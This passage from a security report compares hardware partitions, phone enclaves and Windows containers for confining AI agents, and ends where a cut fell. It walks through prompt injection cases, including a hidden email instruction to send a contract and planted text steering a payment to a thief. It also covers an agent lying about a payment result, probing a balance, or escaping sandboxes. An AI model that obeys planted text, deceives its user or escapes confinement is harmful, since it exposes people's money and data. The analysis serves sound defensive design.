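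Sole use of the network prevents other programs on the phone from watching the banking program's traffic. It does not protect against attackers elsewhere on the network, so the program still needs encryption, which the team had not yet added to the prototype. Without encryption, both the balance and the checks are vulnerable, because the expected values in step 6 arrive over the same connection and an outsider could replace them.

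### The trusted computing base, item by item

Yao and colleagues list the trusted computing base (TCB) of a TrustZone phone and of their own phone. The lists cover confidentiality (attackers cannot read a program's data), integrity (attackers cannot alter the data or the program), and availability.

| Component | TrustZone phone | Split-trust phone |
|---|---|---|
| The sensitive program and the libraries it uses | Trusted | Trusted |
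| Root of trust (boot code, security chip, vendor's certification) | Trusted | Trusted |
| Security monitor (the secure world's operating system and switching code) | Trusted | Does not exist |
| Processor | Trusted | Not trusted |
| Memory | Trusted | Not trusted |
| Internal connections | Trusted | Not trusted |
| Input and output devices | Trusted | Not trusted, except storage for general availability |
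| Programmable protection hardware | Trusted | Does not exist |
| Mailboxes, reset guard and arbiter | Do not exist | Trusted |
| Main operating system | Trusted for availability | Not trusted |
| Resource manager | Does not exist | Trusted for general availability |

"Trusted" here means strongly trusted. Ana's banking program still relies on its processor to add numbers correctly, but on the split-trust phone that processor never has to withstand a hostile program while the banking program is using it.

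The TrustZone list has eight items for confidentiality and integrity, and the split-trust list has five. A machine that ran only one sensitive program would still need two, the program and the root of trust. The number of items matters less than their complexity. A modern processor is far too complicated for anyone to check completely, while the mailbox, the reset guard, the arbiter and the permanent boot memory together take 1,630 lines of hardware description and 800 lines of Python.

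These four components are small enough to meet Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse the protection mechanism completely. The team proved 20 theorems about them with an automatic tool. One states that a domain without exclusive access to a mailbox cannot read or write its queue, and another that a domain loses access when its quota expires. The tool proves such a theorem by showing that it holds for the first few clock cycles and that, whenever it has held for that many cycles in a row, it also holds in the next. While proving the theorems, the team found and fixed an error in the delegation logic.

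The proofs don't cover the banking program, the boot code or the security chip. The authors rely on the chip technology being mature, although researchers have demonstrated timing attacks on such chips. They chose the 20 theorems by working back from the guarantees they wanted to give, so any requirement they overlooked would have no proof.

### Keeping a device and getting one in the first place

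Session availability only begins once a program has its devices. A compromised resource manager cannot interrupt Ana's banking session, but it can indefinitely prevent one from starting. Yao and colleagues use the term "general availability" for the stronger guarantee that a program can run when it needs to and still find the data it stored earlier.

Researchers built two versions of an insulin pump program that need different guarantees of availability. In the first, the patient enters the dose. The program needs sole use of the pump for a short time, so that no other program can take over the session after the pump has been unlocked. Session availability is enough for that. The second version reads a glucose monitor at fixed intervals and uses earlier readings to calculate the dose. It has to start on time without being prompted and have access to those readings, so the patient must trust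 the resource manager to schedule the program and the storage domain to keep its data.

Storage is an exception because many programs keep data on the same device. After a reset, the resource manager has to tell the storage domain which section the next program may use, so the program cannot receive the domain in a perfectly clean state. A compromised storage domain could delete the glucose readings. Cryptography would prevent it from reading them or altering them unnoticed. The design assumes that the program uses this protection, but the prototype lacks it. A separate storage device for every sensitive program would remove the need for this trust, but the designers consider it too expensive.

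### The prototype

The team built the design on a development board that combines a conventional Arm processor with an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. The Arm processor runs Linux as the untrusted domain. Seven simple microcontrollers on the FPGA run the other domains: two protected domains, the resource manager, and one each for keyboard input, text output, storage and a wired network. An eighth microcontroller only relays messages to the security chip. Twelve mailboxes connect the domains. The microcontrollers run at 100 MHz, have no cache and split 3.2 MB of memory into fixed portions.

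To estimate what the design would add to a real phone chip, the team converted the FPGA's resources into transistors:

- 69,999 look-up tables at 36 transistors each make 2.5 million.
- 63,188 flip-flops at 24 transistors each make 1.5 million.
- 27.06 million bits of memory at 6 transistors each make 162.4 million.

The added hardware totals 166.4 million transistors, about 1.1% of the roughly 15 billion in Apple's A15 phone chip. The paper gives a range of 1–2%. Nearly all of the added transistors are for memory. At six transistors per bit, each further megabyte would add about 50 million, so keeping the addition small depends on keeping sensitive programs small.

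Ordinary programs lose almost no speed. A task that read, sorted and wrote back 100 files over the network took 3.86 seconds, against 3.84 seconds on a conventional machine with the same processor. Protected programs are much slower:

| Measurement | Protected domain | Ordinary domain or conventional machine |
|---|---|---|
| Network speed | 0.567 Mbit/s | 943 Mbit/s |
| Network round trip | 23.92 ms | 0.17 ms |
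| Reading a 1 MB file, computing its hash and sending the hash | 1.75 s | 0.23 s |
| Energy for that file task | 2.03 J | 0.63 J |

A protected program's network connection is more than 1,600 times slower than an ordinary one. At 0.567 Mbit/s, a one-megabyte photo takes about 14 seconds to transfer, though a bank balance needs only a tiny fraction of that data. The connection is slow partly because the team added a delay to work around what it believes is a bug in a supplier's network component. The team thinks it could make the connection about ten times faster, which would still leave it more than 150 times slower than an ordinary one.

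When no other program needed the same devices, the banking program took 2.38 seconds to launch, including obtaining its devices, carrying out the attestation and showing the login prompt. If the network is already in use, the program has to wait for it and then takes roughly another four seconds to set up the connection. The measured launch used 3.21 joules, and a full battery in Google's Pixel 7 holds enough energy for nearly 19,000 such launches.

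Sole use also interrupts the ordinary side of the phone. While Linux was reading a 100 MB file, which normally takes 24 seconds, the team started a protected program that read and wrote 1 MB. Linux could not use the storage for 2.58 seconds. The team expects short gaps like this to cause few problems, because phone apps already have to handle connections that drop as people move around. It also suggests giving a phone two domains of the same type, such as Wi-Fi for ordinary programs and the mobile network for sensitive ones.

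Yao and colleagues published the hardware design, the operating system and an emulator for people without the board, so other researchers can check much of this. Conference reviewers replicated the results, and the work won the conference's award for best research artifact, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Computing's Top 30* (2025).

### Limits of the design

The prototype does not fully meet its own rule that domains share no hardware. All its domains use the same clock source, and those on the FPGA also share a power supply. This matters because some attacks break a TEE's protection through the chip's own energy management, as described in *Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024), a survey of attacks on TEEs. The prototype avoids one such route because its protected domains run at a fixed voltage and speed. A commercial version with adjustable processors would need power-management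 software that leaks nothing between domains, and the prototype's authors recommend formally verifying this software.

The prototype emulates the security chip on a separate Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer. A real phone would need a modified chip, because existing ones have the wrong number of registers and the wrong rules about who may write to them. The prototype also has no touchscreen or Wi-Fi. For the speed tests, the team used part of main memory in place of a storage device, because the board's own storage was wired to the Arm processor and the memory card reader they attached to the FPGA was slow.

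The design itself has other limits. The number of protected domains, two in the prototype, caps how many sensitive programs can run at once. All ordinary apps still share one domain, so Ana's photo app is no safer from a malicious game than on any other phone. The design also does not try to defend against an attacker with physical access to the phone.

Yao and colleagues set out to defend against malicious programs running on the phone, which may exploit any flaw in its software or hardware, and against malicious network messages. They state that an attacker who compromises the protected program can change what it does. The hardware protects the banking program from other programs on the phone, but it cannot make the banking program handle input safely. Banking software can treat input as plain data and check it against fixed rules, which is much harder for an AI agent that takes instructions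 from text.

### Later designs

The lead author's page, *Zhihao "Zephyr" Yao*, carries news up to July 2026 but lists no direct successor to OctopOS among its selected publications. The closest follow-up from the same group, *ProvCam* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), applies the idea of a small TCB to one device, a camera module that generates cryptographic proof that a video is authentic. It works with existing camera software, which makes it much easier to adopt than a redesigned phone.

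*It's TEEtime* (Groschupp, Kuhne and colleagues, 2022), from ETH Zurich, takes a different approach that keeps current phone chips. The design divides a phone into domains that share its hardware, and privileged firmware reassigns devices such as the display between domains while the phone is running. The user no longer has to trust Android or a hypervisor (software that runs virtual machines), but every domain has to trust the firmware and a shared processor, both of which Yao and colleagues wanted to remove from the trusted computing base. The design also does not protect against denial of service, so it cannot guarantee a session that nobody can interrupt.

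Kuhne and colleagues later tried to stop the secure world from reading Android's memory. They concluded that TrustZone alone cannot do this, because the secure world always configures the hardware that controls access to memory. Their design relies on a newer Arm feature that can give each processor core its own table of permitted memory. They could not get chips with this feature, so they tested the design on a simulator, as the TEEtime team had done with its prototype.

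*Ringmaster* (2026) addresses availability, aiming to keep time-sensitive programs running in TrustZone. It requires independent control of power, clock speed and voltage, and a timer that the main operating system cannot switch off. These serve a similar purpose to the quotas and the reset guard, but memory boundaries remain programmable, so the software that sets them must be trustworthy.

Of these designs, TEEtime is the closest to everyday use. CyberInsider's *ETH Zurich researchers unveil privacy first smartphone architecture* reports that a spin-off company, Soverli, is turning it into a product. The company raised $2.6 million for a system that runs beside Android or iOS on commercial phones without hardware changes, according to Tech.eu's *Soverli raises $2.6M to develop sovereign smartphone architecture* (2025). Its pilot users include police and firefighting units, which need to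 keep communicating even when an attack or configuration error disables Android, according to TechRadar's *This intriguing startup wants to create the world's most secure smartphones*.

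## On which side of the partition should an AI agent run?

Split-trust hardware protects a program in one domain from programs in all the others. An AI agent could need this protection because it holds Ana's messages and access tokens. The rest of the phone could also need protection from the agent, because a stranger's text may be steering it. The agent could run with the ordinary apps while banking, keys and health records sit in protected domains. It could run inside a protected domain, close to the sensitive data. It could also run alone in its own domain, or even on a separate device.

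The side an AI agent runs on determines what it can reach, what can reach it, and what the two sides share. Yao and colleagues designed their phone for programs such as banking apps and did not test it with AI agents, so any claim about using it to confine one is an inference from the design.

### Separations that phones already have

TrustZone needs a small operating system for its secure world. Google offers phone makers one called Trusty, which can handle mobile payments, PINs and fingerprints, according to Android's *Trusty TEE*. Android sends calculations that involve a secret key to Trusty, which keeps the key and returns the result.

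An agent would not fit easily in the secure world. A single party develops all of Trusty's apps and packages them with its kernel in one signed image, so outside developers cannot add their own. Each extra app would also enlarge the trusted computing base, because apps in the secure world can use the device's secrets. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri et al., 2026) adds that TrustZone divides memory in advance and suits small services from the manufacturer. Even a small language model takes up hundreds of megabytes.

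Some phones also have a secure enclave, a separate processor for secrets. Yao and colleagues point to Apple's Secure Enclave, which guards the user's secret data and controls the fingerprint and face sensors. They also point to a security core in Google's Pixel 6 that manages keys and checks the phone's software at startup. Both resemble the protected domains of a split-trust phone, except that they run only a few tasks chosen by the manufacturer.

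Keeping a key inside the enclave does not stop other programs from using it, because any program with permission to request a signature can still have a message signed. If Ana's agent has that permission and the enclave signs without requiring her approval, the agent can get any message signed even though it cannot steal the key.

Android's protected virtual machines have room for much larger programs. A hypervisor called pKVM runs beneath Android and controls which memory each virtual machine can use. The processor translates each memory address a program uses twice, first with a table that the kernel controls and then with one that pKVM controls. pKVM tracks the owner of each page of memory and adds a page to a machine's table only if that machine owns the page or the owner has shared it. If malware takes over Android's kernel and tries to read a page that belongs to a protected machine,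 the processor blocks the read because the second table has no entry for that page. Android's developer documentation page *Security* describes the two sides as mutually distrusting, so a protected machine cannot read Android's memory either.

Ana could not simply install OpenClaw in one of these machines. Only apps signed with the platform key, which the phone maker controls, can ask to create them, and the bootloader accepts only machine images signed by Google or the device's vendor.

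The part of pKVM that enforces the memory rules has roughly 10,000 lines of code, compared with about 20 million in the Linux kernel. pKVM has also passed a SESIP Level 5 evaluation, which, according to SecurityWeek, means evaluators judged it resistant to highly skilled and well-funded attackers. Google presents the evaluation as preparation for AI that handles very personal data.

*Bringing Confidential Computing to Android* (Kuhne, Sridhara and colleagues, 2026) still describes the hypervisor as a weak point. One bug that leaves a memory page in two tables could expose a protected machine to Android. The hypervisor can also read everything in Android and in every protected machine, so an attacker who broke into it from one machine would gain access to all of them. Encrypting the memory would hardly help, because Android, the hypervisor and the protected machines would all use the same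 key.

They prefer Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), in which firmware assigns each page of memory to one of four "worlds" and hardware checks every access against that assignment. Virtual machines in the "realm" world stay private even if an attacker controls both Android and the hypervisor. Kuhne and colleagues compared four ways of dividing Android and the protected machines among the worlds, and concluded that Android should stay in the normal world while the protected machines move to the realm world. But no chips with CCA were on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues published their paper in April 2026.

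### An agent among the ordinary apps

The simplest arrangement leaves the agent where it is and moves sensitive programs and data to the trusted side of the partition. On a split-trust phone, the agent would run in the untrusted domain under Android, with whatever permissions Android grants it. If the agent ran a command that exploited a flaw in Android's kernel, it would control every ordinary app and all their data. But it could only send messages to the banking program, not read its memory, which sits behind another processor.

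The agent itself gets no extra protection. It shares a processor, memory and kernel with every game Ana installs. So a malicious game that takes over the kernel can read the agent's notes, copy its access tokens or rewrite the rules in its harness.

This arrangement works with any agent, including one Ana downloaded from a developer she has never heard of, because the protection does not depend on how the agent was built. It also suits the hardware, because banking programs and key stores are few and small enough for the prototype's slow protected domains to accommodate.

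However, the partition protects only what somebody has moved behind it. Ana's mail would probably stay on the ordinary side, and access to a mailbox often gives access to other accounts. If her bank resets passwords by email, an agent that reads her mail could request a reset and log in through the bank's website without using the protected domain. To prevent the agent from making payments this way, the bank would have to refuse payment requests from anything except the protected program. It could do so using attestation, which lets its server check which software sent a request.

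### Paying a bill

Suppose Ana's electricity company emails her a bill for €84.20 and she asks her agent to pay it. The agent runs with the ordinary apps, and a banking program runs in a protected domain. The banking program is like the one Yao and colleagues built, but extended to make payments.

1. The agent reads the bill and extracts the payee, account number and amount. It might misread them, or a forged bill might fool it. It cannot look up Ana's bank password or balance, because the banking program does not share them with the ordinary side.

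2. The agent sends the banking program a message with fixed fields for the payee's name, the account number and the amount. It can fill these fields with anything, and it can send fifty requests to wear Ana down. It cannot move money, because the program treats each message as a proposal. The program does have to withstand malformed messages, but code that reads a few short fields is small enough to test thoroughly.

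3. The banking program obtains sole use of the screen, keyboard and network, checks that they are clean, and shows the secret that Ana and the bank agreed on. Until the session ends, the agent cannot read the screen, draw over it or press a key. Before the session starts, though, the agent may be able to use the ordinary screen to show a fake bank page and ask for her password. The fake page would lack the secret, but Ana has to notice that.

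4. The program shows the payee and the amount. It displays the same values that it will send to the bank, so the agent cannot show Ana one account and pay another. If the agent named the wrong payee in its request, however, the wrong payee appears on the screen. Somebody who expects to pay "City Power" may well accept "City Power Services". Ana overlooks the difference.

5. Ana confirms on the keyboard. The agent cannot do this for her. It can influence her beforehand, perhaps by mentioning that the electricity company has changed its account.

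6. The bank makes the payment, and the program sends the agent a receipt that contains the request's number and the word "paid" or "not paid". The agent can lie to Ana about the result, for example by reporting a failure so that she pays again. It cannot alter the bank's record, which she can check in the banking program.

In this example, a thief receives €84.20 even though every component works as designed. The hardware guarantees that Ana saw the true destination of her money and that she, not the agent, approved the payment, but it has no information about whom she owes.

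Ordinary code in the protected domain can make the mistake less likely. It could look up the name the bank has registered to the account number and show that instead of the name the agent supplied. It could also keep a list of people Ana has paid before, mark everyone else as new, and delay or cap first payments. The agent could not add a name to that list, because the list is on the other side of the partition. These checks would catch many wrong payees, but not a thief Ana has already paid.

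The receipt could also reveal Ana's balance. Suppose the program checked whether Ana could afford a payment before asking her to approve it, and told the agent if she couldn't. The agent could propose €8,192, learn whether she had that much, and halve the remaining range with each further proposal. It would find any balance below €16,384 to within a euro in 14 requests (2^14 = 16,384), and Ana would not see the rejected ones. To prevent this, the program can send the same "not paid" message for every failure, and send it only after Ana has responded.

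Without the partition, an agent logged in to the bank's website can see the balance, choose the payee and click "Confirm" itself. The partition limits the agent to proposing a payment for Ana to judge.

### An agent inside a protected domain

Google has chosen the opposite arrangement for Android, bringing the assistant to the sensitive data. Its system, AISeal, was among the Android 17 features covered in Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* (2026), and Google published the architecture in October. Ang and Jiang (2026), in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*, describe a vault inside a protected virtual machine. Several services share the vault to save memory and battery power:

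- databases that store and index personal information in encrypted form
- language models that run on the phone
- agents that combine the personal information with the models' output.

In one example, an assistant looks up Ana's appointments in the database and has a model summarise them. Both steps happen inside the vault, and controls at the exit are meant to let only the finished summary out to Android. Even an attacker with full control of Android should not be able to read the appointments themselves.

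Most of this is still a plan. Google has begun to roll out the protected storage but has given no date for moving models and agents into the vault, according to El Balad's *صندوق أسود داخل هاتفك.. سلاح جوجل الجديد لحماية رسائلك وبياناتك من الاختراق*. Google also has not named the phones that have the storage. The chip maker MediaTek has announced support in one of its processors, but a phone with a suitable chip may not run its assistant in the vault. Moving existing AI software there also takes work, because code in a protected machine has to follow a new programming model, according to Farina, Della Corte and colleagues in *AnBridge*.

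An agent in the finished vault would be well protected from malicious apps, but it would sit beside an index of Ana's emails, messages and calendar, probably the most complete record of her life on the phone. Ang and Jiang write that access controls inside the vault will keep its services apart. Those controls would have to be very good, because pKVM only isolates virtual machines from each other, not services within the same machine. Strangers can also reach the agent by emailing Ana, because the index includes the emails she receives.

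AgenTEE, a system built by Abdollahi and colleagues, divides the work more finely. The agent's code, the language model and each outside company's app run in separate virtual machines under CCA. Each machine starts from a public image and sends its owner signed evidence of the software it is running. After checking the evidence, the owner sends the machine secrets, such as the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or the agent's system prompt, over an encrypted connection. The machines then communicate through shared memory that Android cannot read. An ordinary app passes Ana's requests to the agent but cannot inspect the agent's virtual machine.

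Because no chips with CCA were on sale, the researchers measured AgenTEE on a small hobbyist board that imitates them. They ran a chatbot and a trip planner with two small models, and compared AgenTEE with two weaker forms of separation, in which the agent and the model ran either as ordinary processes or in ordinary virtual machines. The times are medians over nine requests.

| Agent and model | Processes | Virtual machines | AgenTEE | Slowdown against processes | Slowdown against virtual machines |
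|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT-2 Medium | 93.45 s | 96.29 s | 98.25 s | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Chatbot, Llama 3.2 1B | 277.80 s | 284.90 s | 289.55 s | 4.2% | 1.6% |
| Trip planner, GPT-2 Medium | 163.82 s | 168.99 s | 170.77 s | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| Trip planner, Llama 3.2 1B | 462.31 s | 473.26 s | 485.18 s | 4.9% | 2.5% |

The 4.9% in the last row is calculated from the measured times. Abdollahi and colleagues report 4.08%, which is close to the slowdown for the model's computation alone. Both figures are below the 5.15% that they report as the maximum overhead.

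The separation adds little delay because almost all the time goes into running the model. Five minutes is too long to wait for a chatbot, but the board is much weaker than a phone and ran the models without a graphics chip, and the researchers expect real devices to be far faster. Faster models could make the communication delay more noticeable. The tests also covered only the exchange between the agent and its model, not outside apps. An agent that calls tools hundreds of times would send many more messages between machines, and the tests did not measure how much delay that would add.

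### What the enclave leaves open

Running an agent in an enclave protects its data from a compromised system but does not necessarily protect the device from the agent, as two attacks on the same assistant show.

In one attack, a malicious game takes over Android's kernel and tries to read the assistant's memory. The read fails because pKVM's table has no entry for those pages. In the other, Ana receives an email with a hidden instruction to send her latest contract to a certain address. The assistant reads the email inside the vault, finds the contract there and makes a permitted request to send a message. None of this involves forbidden memory access, so pKVM does not intervene.

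Attestation would not reveal the second attack either. It proves that the expected program is running unmodified, as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains. Prompt injection changes only the text the program reads, so the hijacked assistant would have the same fingerprint as one that had not been hijacked.

The controls at the vault's exit might block the contract. They could do so easily if the assistant may return only a few kinds of answer, such as a list of times. If it may return free text, a filter would have to interpret Ana's request to reliably tell a summary of her week from a summary of her contract.

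AgenTEE has the same gap because it was designed for other attackers. It aims to stop Android and the participating companies from stealing one another's model weights, code and credentials, and to protect those assets from the device's owner, who may be malicious. It mentions prompt injection as a reason why agents need strong isolation, and notes that attackers can tailor an injection better once they have seen the system prompt, so hiding the prompt helps a little. But if the agent's machine is allowed to request a transfer from a banking app's machine, a hijacked agent can request one too. Separate machines only prevent it from reading the banking app's secrets.

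Three of AgenTEE's designers, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), state this limit themselves in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of hardware protection for agents. They deliberately keep its scope narrower than agent safety, focusing on attackers who control the infrastructure. They warn that a boundary around one component does not automatically cover an agent's memory services and tools.

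Cryptography Engineering's *apples siri ai or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026) makes a similar argument about Apple's assistant, which sends some of its work to protected servers. An AI that only processes data there is like a human assistant locked in a room with Ana's files and no phone. The files are safe, but the assistant can do little beyond summarising and drafting. Once the AI is allowed to search the web and send invitations, Ana's privacy depends on its judgement, however secure the servers are.

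Google's practice fits this view. According to AndroidGuys' *Google details security and privacy framework for Gemini Intelligence on Android*, Google uses protected virtual machines to guard data, but relies on app permissions, purchase confirmations and separate defences against prompt injection to limit what its Gemini assistant does.

Some enclaves, however, also confine the code inside them. pKVM's memory boundary works in both directions. If an agent in a protected machine runs a malicious command that takes over the kernel there, it still cannot read Android's memory. The same command on an ordinary desktop could expose everything Ana has. CCA's hardware check stops Android from reading the realm world's memory but lets the realm world read Android's, according to the access rules that Kuhne and colleagues set out. Page tables in the realm world therefore have to block that access.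 TrustZone's secure world has the same one-way access.

Whether a runaway agent can be stopped also depends on the hardware. Android can shut down a protected virtual machine at any time, which is a weakness if the machine is calculating an insulin dose but useful if it contains a runaway agent. On a split-trust phone, nobody can take a device such as the screen away from a program before its quota runs out. If a hijacked agent had the screen and keyboard for a minute, Ana could not interrupt it as Yue interrupted hers, because the guarantee that protects a banking session would also protect the agent. A phone maker who put agents in protected domains would therefore want to give them very short sessions, or none with the devices Ana needs to stop them.

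Finally, a monitor running in Android cannot inspect memory that Android cannot read. It could read the requests that leave the vault, but not the email that prompted them. To read both, it would have to run inside the vault, where it would share the agent's machine and be exposed to some of the same risks.

### A domain or device of its own

The agent could instead run in its own partition, separate from both the ordinary apps and the sensitive data. On a split-trust phone, this partition would be another domain with its own processor and memory, connected by mailboxes to a few chosen domains. If the manufacturer built no mailbox between the agent and the health records, no software could add one later. Malicious games could not read the agent's tokens, and the agent could not read the games' or the bank's data. The domains would still take turns using the screen and the network.

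Memory is the main obstacle. The prototype uses six transistors for each bit, and the larger model in the AgenTEE tests is a file of 773 megabytes. Holding it in that kind of memory would take

773 million × 8 × 6 ≈ 37 billion transistors,

nearly two and a half times as many as Apple's whole A15 chip. A real phone would need a separate memory chip of the ordinary, cheaper kind for the agent, and nothing else could use that chip while the agent was idle. Alternatively, the agent's domain could hold only the harness and send each request to a model in a data centre. This would need little memory, but Ana would have to trust the company that runs the model.

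Qualcomm intends to present an AI coprocessor for phones in March 2027, and its chief executive says that some AI companies want to run models with 100 billion parameters on a phone-sized device by 2028, according to TecnoAndroid's *Qualcomm coprocessore AI per Android*. The coprocessor is meant to make AI faster, but it would separate the agent from other apps only if it also had its own memory and could not access theirs.

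Some enthusiasts run their agents on a separate computer such as a Mac Mini. *The AI Privacy Paradox*, by the vendor PlugOS, describes a commercial version called PlugClaw. It is a tiny computer that plugs into a phone or laptop by USB and has its own processor, memory and encrypted storage. The agent runs on this computer and does not automatically get access to the phone. According to the vendor, malware on the phone cannot read what PlugClaw stores. The malware could presumably still record what Ana types and reads, because she uses the phone's screen and keyboard. For larger tasks, PlugClaw sends data to protected servers. If Ana picks a model such as Claude or GPT, the model's provider can read the request.

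A separate device protects whatever Ana keeps off it. But if she logs in to her email on that device so the agent can answer messages, a hijacked agent can send mail in her name as easily as it could from the phone.

The consequences of four attacks show how the arrangements differ. The comparison assumes that Ana's banking program always runs in a protected domain separate from the agent, and that the vault confines agents as Google plans.

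| What happens | Agent among ordinary apps | Agent in a shared vault | Agent on its own device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware takes over Android | It can read the agent's data and use its tokens | It cannot read the vault but can shut it down | It cannot read the device's storage but may record the screen and keyboard |
| The agent takes over the kernel beneath it | It controls all ordinary apps | It controls the vault and its databases | It controls only its own device |
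| Planted text asks for a payment to a thief | The agent can propose the payment | The agent can propose the payment | The agent can propose the payment |
| Planted text asks the agent to email a contract | It succeeds if the agent can read the contract and send mail | It succeeds if the agent can read the contract and send mail | It succeeds if the agent can read the contract and send mail |

Where the agent runs matters a great deal when an attacker compromises software, but hardly at all when an attacker persuades the agent to misuse its permissions. Payments are protected by keeping the banking program out of the agent's reach, wherever the agent runs, and the contract is protected by denying the agent either the file or the means to send it.

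An agent would do best in this comparison if it, the banking program and the personal database each ran in separate virtual machines. The agent would be safe from malware in Android, and a successful attack on its kernel would expose only what it already held. AgenTEE comes close to this layout. Google's shared vault gives up some of that separation to save memory and battery power.

### An assistant needs data from both sides

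The main objection to any partition is that it cuts the agent off from what makes it useful. Ang and Jiang assume that a helpful assistant needs to connect emails, messages, calendar events and activity across apps. Cryptography Engineering gives the example of planning a business dinner for six. The agent has to know when each guest is free, which may be in their text messages, and that one of them, Mike, is severely allergic to Szechuan peppercorn, which he may have mentioned in a conversation months ago. It then has to find a restaurant, book it and invite everybody. The agent would miss the allergy if it couldn't read private messages, and it couldn't book the table without network access.

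Bulk access solves this but gives the agent much more than the task needs. In the same example, an agent that can read every private conversation to learn about the allergy can also read the one that reveals Mike's affair, and Mike didn't agree to let Ana's assistant read his messages. The messaging app Signal now blocks assistants on iPhones and Android phones from capturing its screen for this reason, according to Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026). Signal does not consider protected hardware a full answer, because the platform's owner still decides which privacy guarantees to offer.

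The reply to the objection is that a partition only has to block bulk access. A small program on the sensitive side can answer a specific question without releasing the rest of the data. To find a date, the agent could ask Ana's calendar program which of the next seven evenings are free. The answer is seven yes-or-no values, which do not reveal that she spends Tuesday at a clinic. To check the budget, the agent could ask the banking program to approve a sum, and Ana would see the request on a screen that the agent does not control. Android 17 already applies the idea to contacts. Its picker can give an app temporary access to individual people and particular details, such as a phone number, instead of the whole address book.

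The number of such requests also needs a limit, and they work only for questions that somebody foresaw. A calendar program can offer "free or busy" because people have long wanted to know that. A program that reports guests' allergies from a fixed list would probably include nuts and shellfish but not Szechuan peppercorn.

For routine jobs such as paying bills, finding free evenings or ordering a repeat prescription, designers can define the questions in advance, and the agent loses little by staying on its own side. The dinner is harder. If Ana remembers the peppercorn, she can tell the agent about it in a few seconds. Otherwise, the agent can find out only by reading what Mike wrote to her.

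## How do desktop operating systems limit what an agent can reach?

On a desktop, a program normally gets all the rights of the user who starts it, so the operating system has to tell an agent apart from its user before it can give the agent fewer rights. Microsoft has added several features to Windows for this purpose. On macOS and Linux, agent developers mostly rely on older sandboxing tools that work with any program.

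### A separate account for the agent

In November 2025, Microsoft began offering agent accounts and the agent workspace to Windows Insiders, people who test early versions of Windows. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) explains that each agent works under its own account, in a separate session with its own desktop, while the user keeps working in theirs. Because Windows treats the agent much like a second person, it may warn the user when they shut down the computer that someone else is still using it.

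The account gives the agent its own row in Anderson's table of rights. When the agent asks to open one of Ana's files, Windows checks the file's access list for the agent's account rather than Ana's. At first the agent can open little in her user folder, but it can request access to six "known folders": Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos.

In the earliest test versions, switching the feature on opened these folders to any agent that needed them, and Ana could withdraw access only by switching the whole feature off. Since December 2025, test versions have asked for her consent, and each agent has a settings page with three choices:

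- "Allow always" lets the agent use the folders whenever it needs them.
- "Ask every time" makes Windows prompt Ana at each request.
- "Never allow" makes Windows refuse.

Each choice applies to all six folders, and access means both reading and writing. Ana can't let an agent tidy her Downloads without also letting it change the files in Documents. According to the same page, agent privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound", but a single choice covering six folders is not very granular. Microsoft says it will add finer controls before a general release.

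Some access needs no consent. The agent's account can open any folder that every user of the computer can open, and by default it can use any app installed for all users. If Ana keeps family papers in a public folder, choosing "Never allow" does not protect them.

Agent workspaces in Windows 11 are off by default. Only an administrator can turn them on, and doing so turns them on for everyone who uses the computer. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* still described them as experimental in October 2026.

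### Four kinds of container

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) are more flexible. Microsoft previewed them in June 2026 and made them generally available on 7 October. An agent's developer writes a policy in JSON, a structured text format, and MXC translates it into restrictions the operating system can enforce. The agent cannot change its own rights, according to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*.

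Ana cannot switch MXC on for an agent that was not built to use it. Developers build MXC into their own programs; as IlSoftware.it points out, it is not an app or a Windows setting. According to Clubic, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw already support it, and support is still to come for Claude Code, Perplexity and Manus.

MXC offers four kinds of container:

| Container | What it separates | What it still shares | Suitable tasks | State in late 2026 |
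|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Files and network addresses outside the policy | The user's session and the Windows kernel | Running code that a model has just written | Released |
| Session | Account, desktop, clipboard, keyboard and mouse input | The Windows kernel | Long jobs, and agents that operate apps | Released |
| Linux | A Linux system inside a virtual machine | Any Windows folders mounted in it | Software development with Linux tools | Released |
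| Micro-virtual machine | A small system with its own kernel | The hypervisor and any data passed in | Untrusted code or sensitive data | Experimental |

On Windows, a process container builds on an older feature called AppContainer, which gives a process an extra identity. Windows opens a file for such a process only if the file's access list allows both that identity and the user. Origin examined MXC's source code in June and found that it also uses Job Objects, a Windows feature for limiting groups of processes, to restrict what the process can do with the user interface. The container starts quickly, which suits a coding agent that runs many short commands. But the process shares a kernel with everything else Ana runs, so a kernel flaw could let the process escape the container.

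A session container gives the agent a separate account, as the agent workspace does. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) says that this reduces the risk of an agent faking windows on the user's screen or typing into the user's programs. The agent also has a separate clipboard, so if a web page tricks it into copying a malicious command, the command does not end up on Ana's clipboard, where she might paste it. The June preview supported only sessions without a visible desktop, but the October release adds a graphical environment, according to Clubic.

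The Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine on a Windows computer. A Windows program can mount a folder there when it is needed, as Box of Cables' *wslc* describes. A Linux command in the container cannot open the user's Documents folder by name unless that folder has been mounted.

Microsoft's argument for micro-virtual machines is that language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes. A program that takes over the kernel of a micro-virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor. The extra protection need not be slow. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a developer's online notes, cites documentation for one version that starts in about 100 milliseconds and uses about 100 MB of memory. An agent that ran 300 commands in an hour, each in a fresh machine, would spend

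300 × 0.1 = 30 seconds

waiting for them to start. That fast start depends on a saved snapshot that exists only on Windows.

It is unclear how well the released containers would resist an attacker. In June, Microsoft warned developers that some of the policies MXC generated were too permissive and that nobody should treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. According to the developer's notes, Microsoft removed the warning the day before the October release without changing any of the underlying mechanisms at the same time. The developer still regards MXC as protection against accidents more than against a determined attacker. That seems a reasonable view of process containers until outside researchers have tried to break them.

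### A policy for one website folder

Clubic gives the example of an agent that may work on a website's code but not see the user's personal documents. For Ana's agent, such a policy might read:

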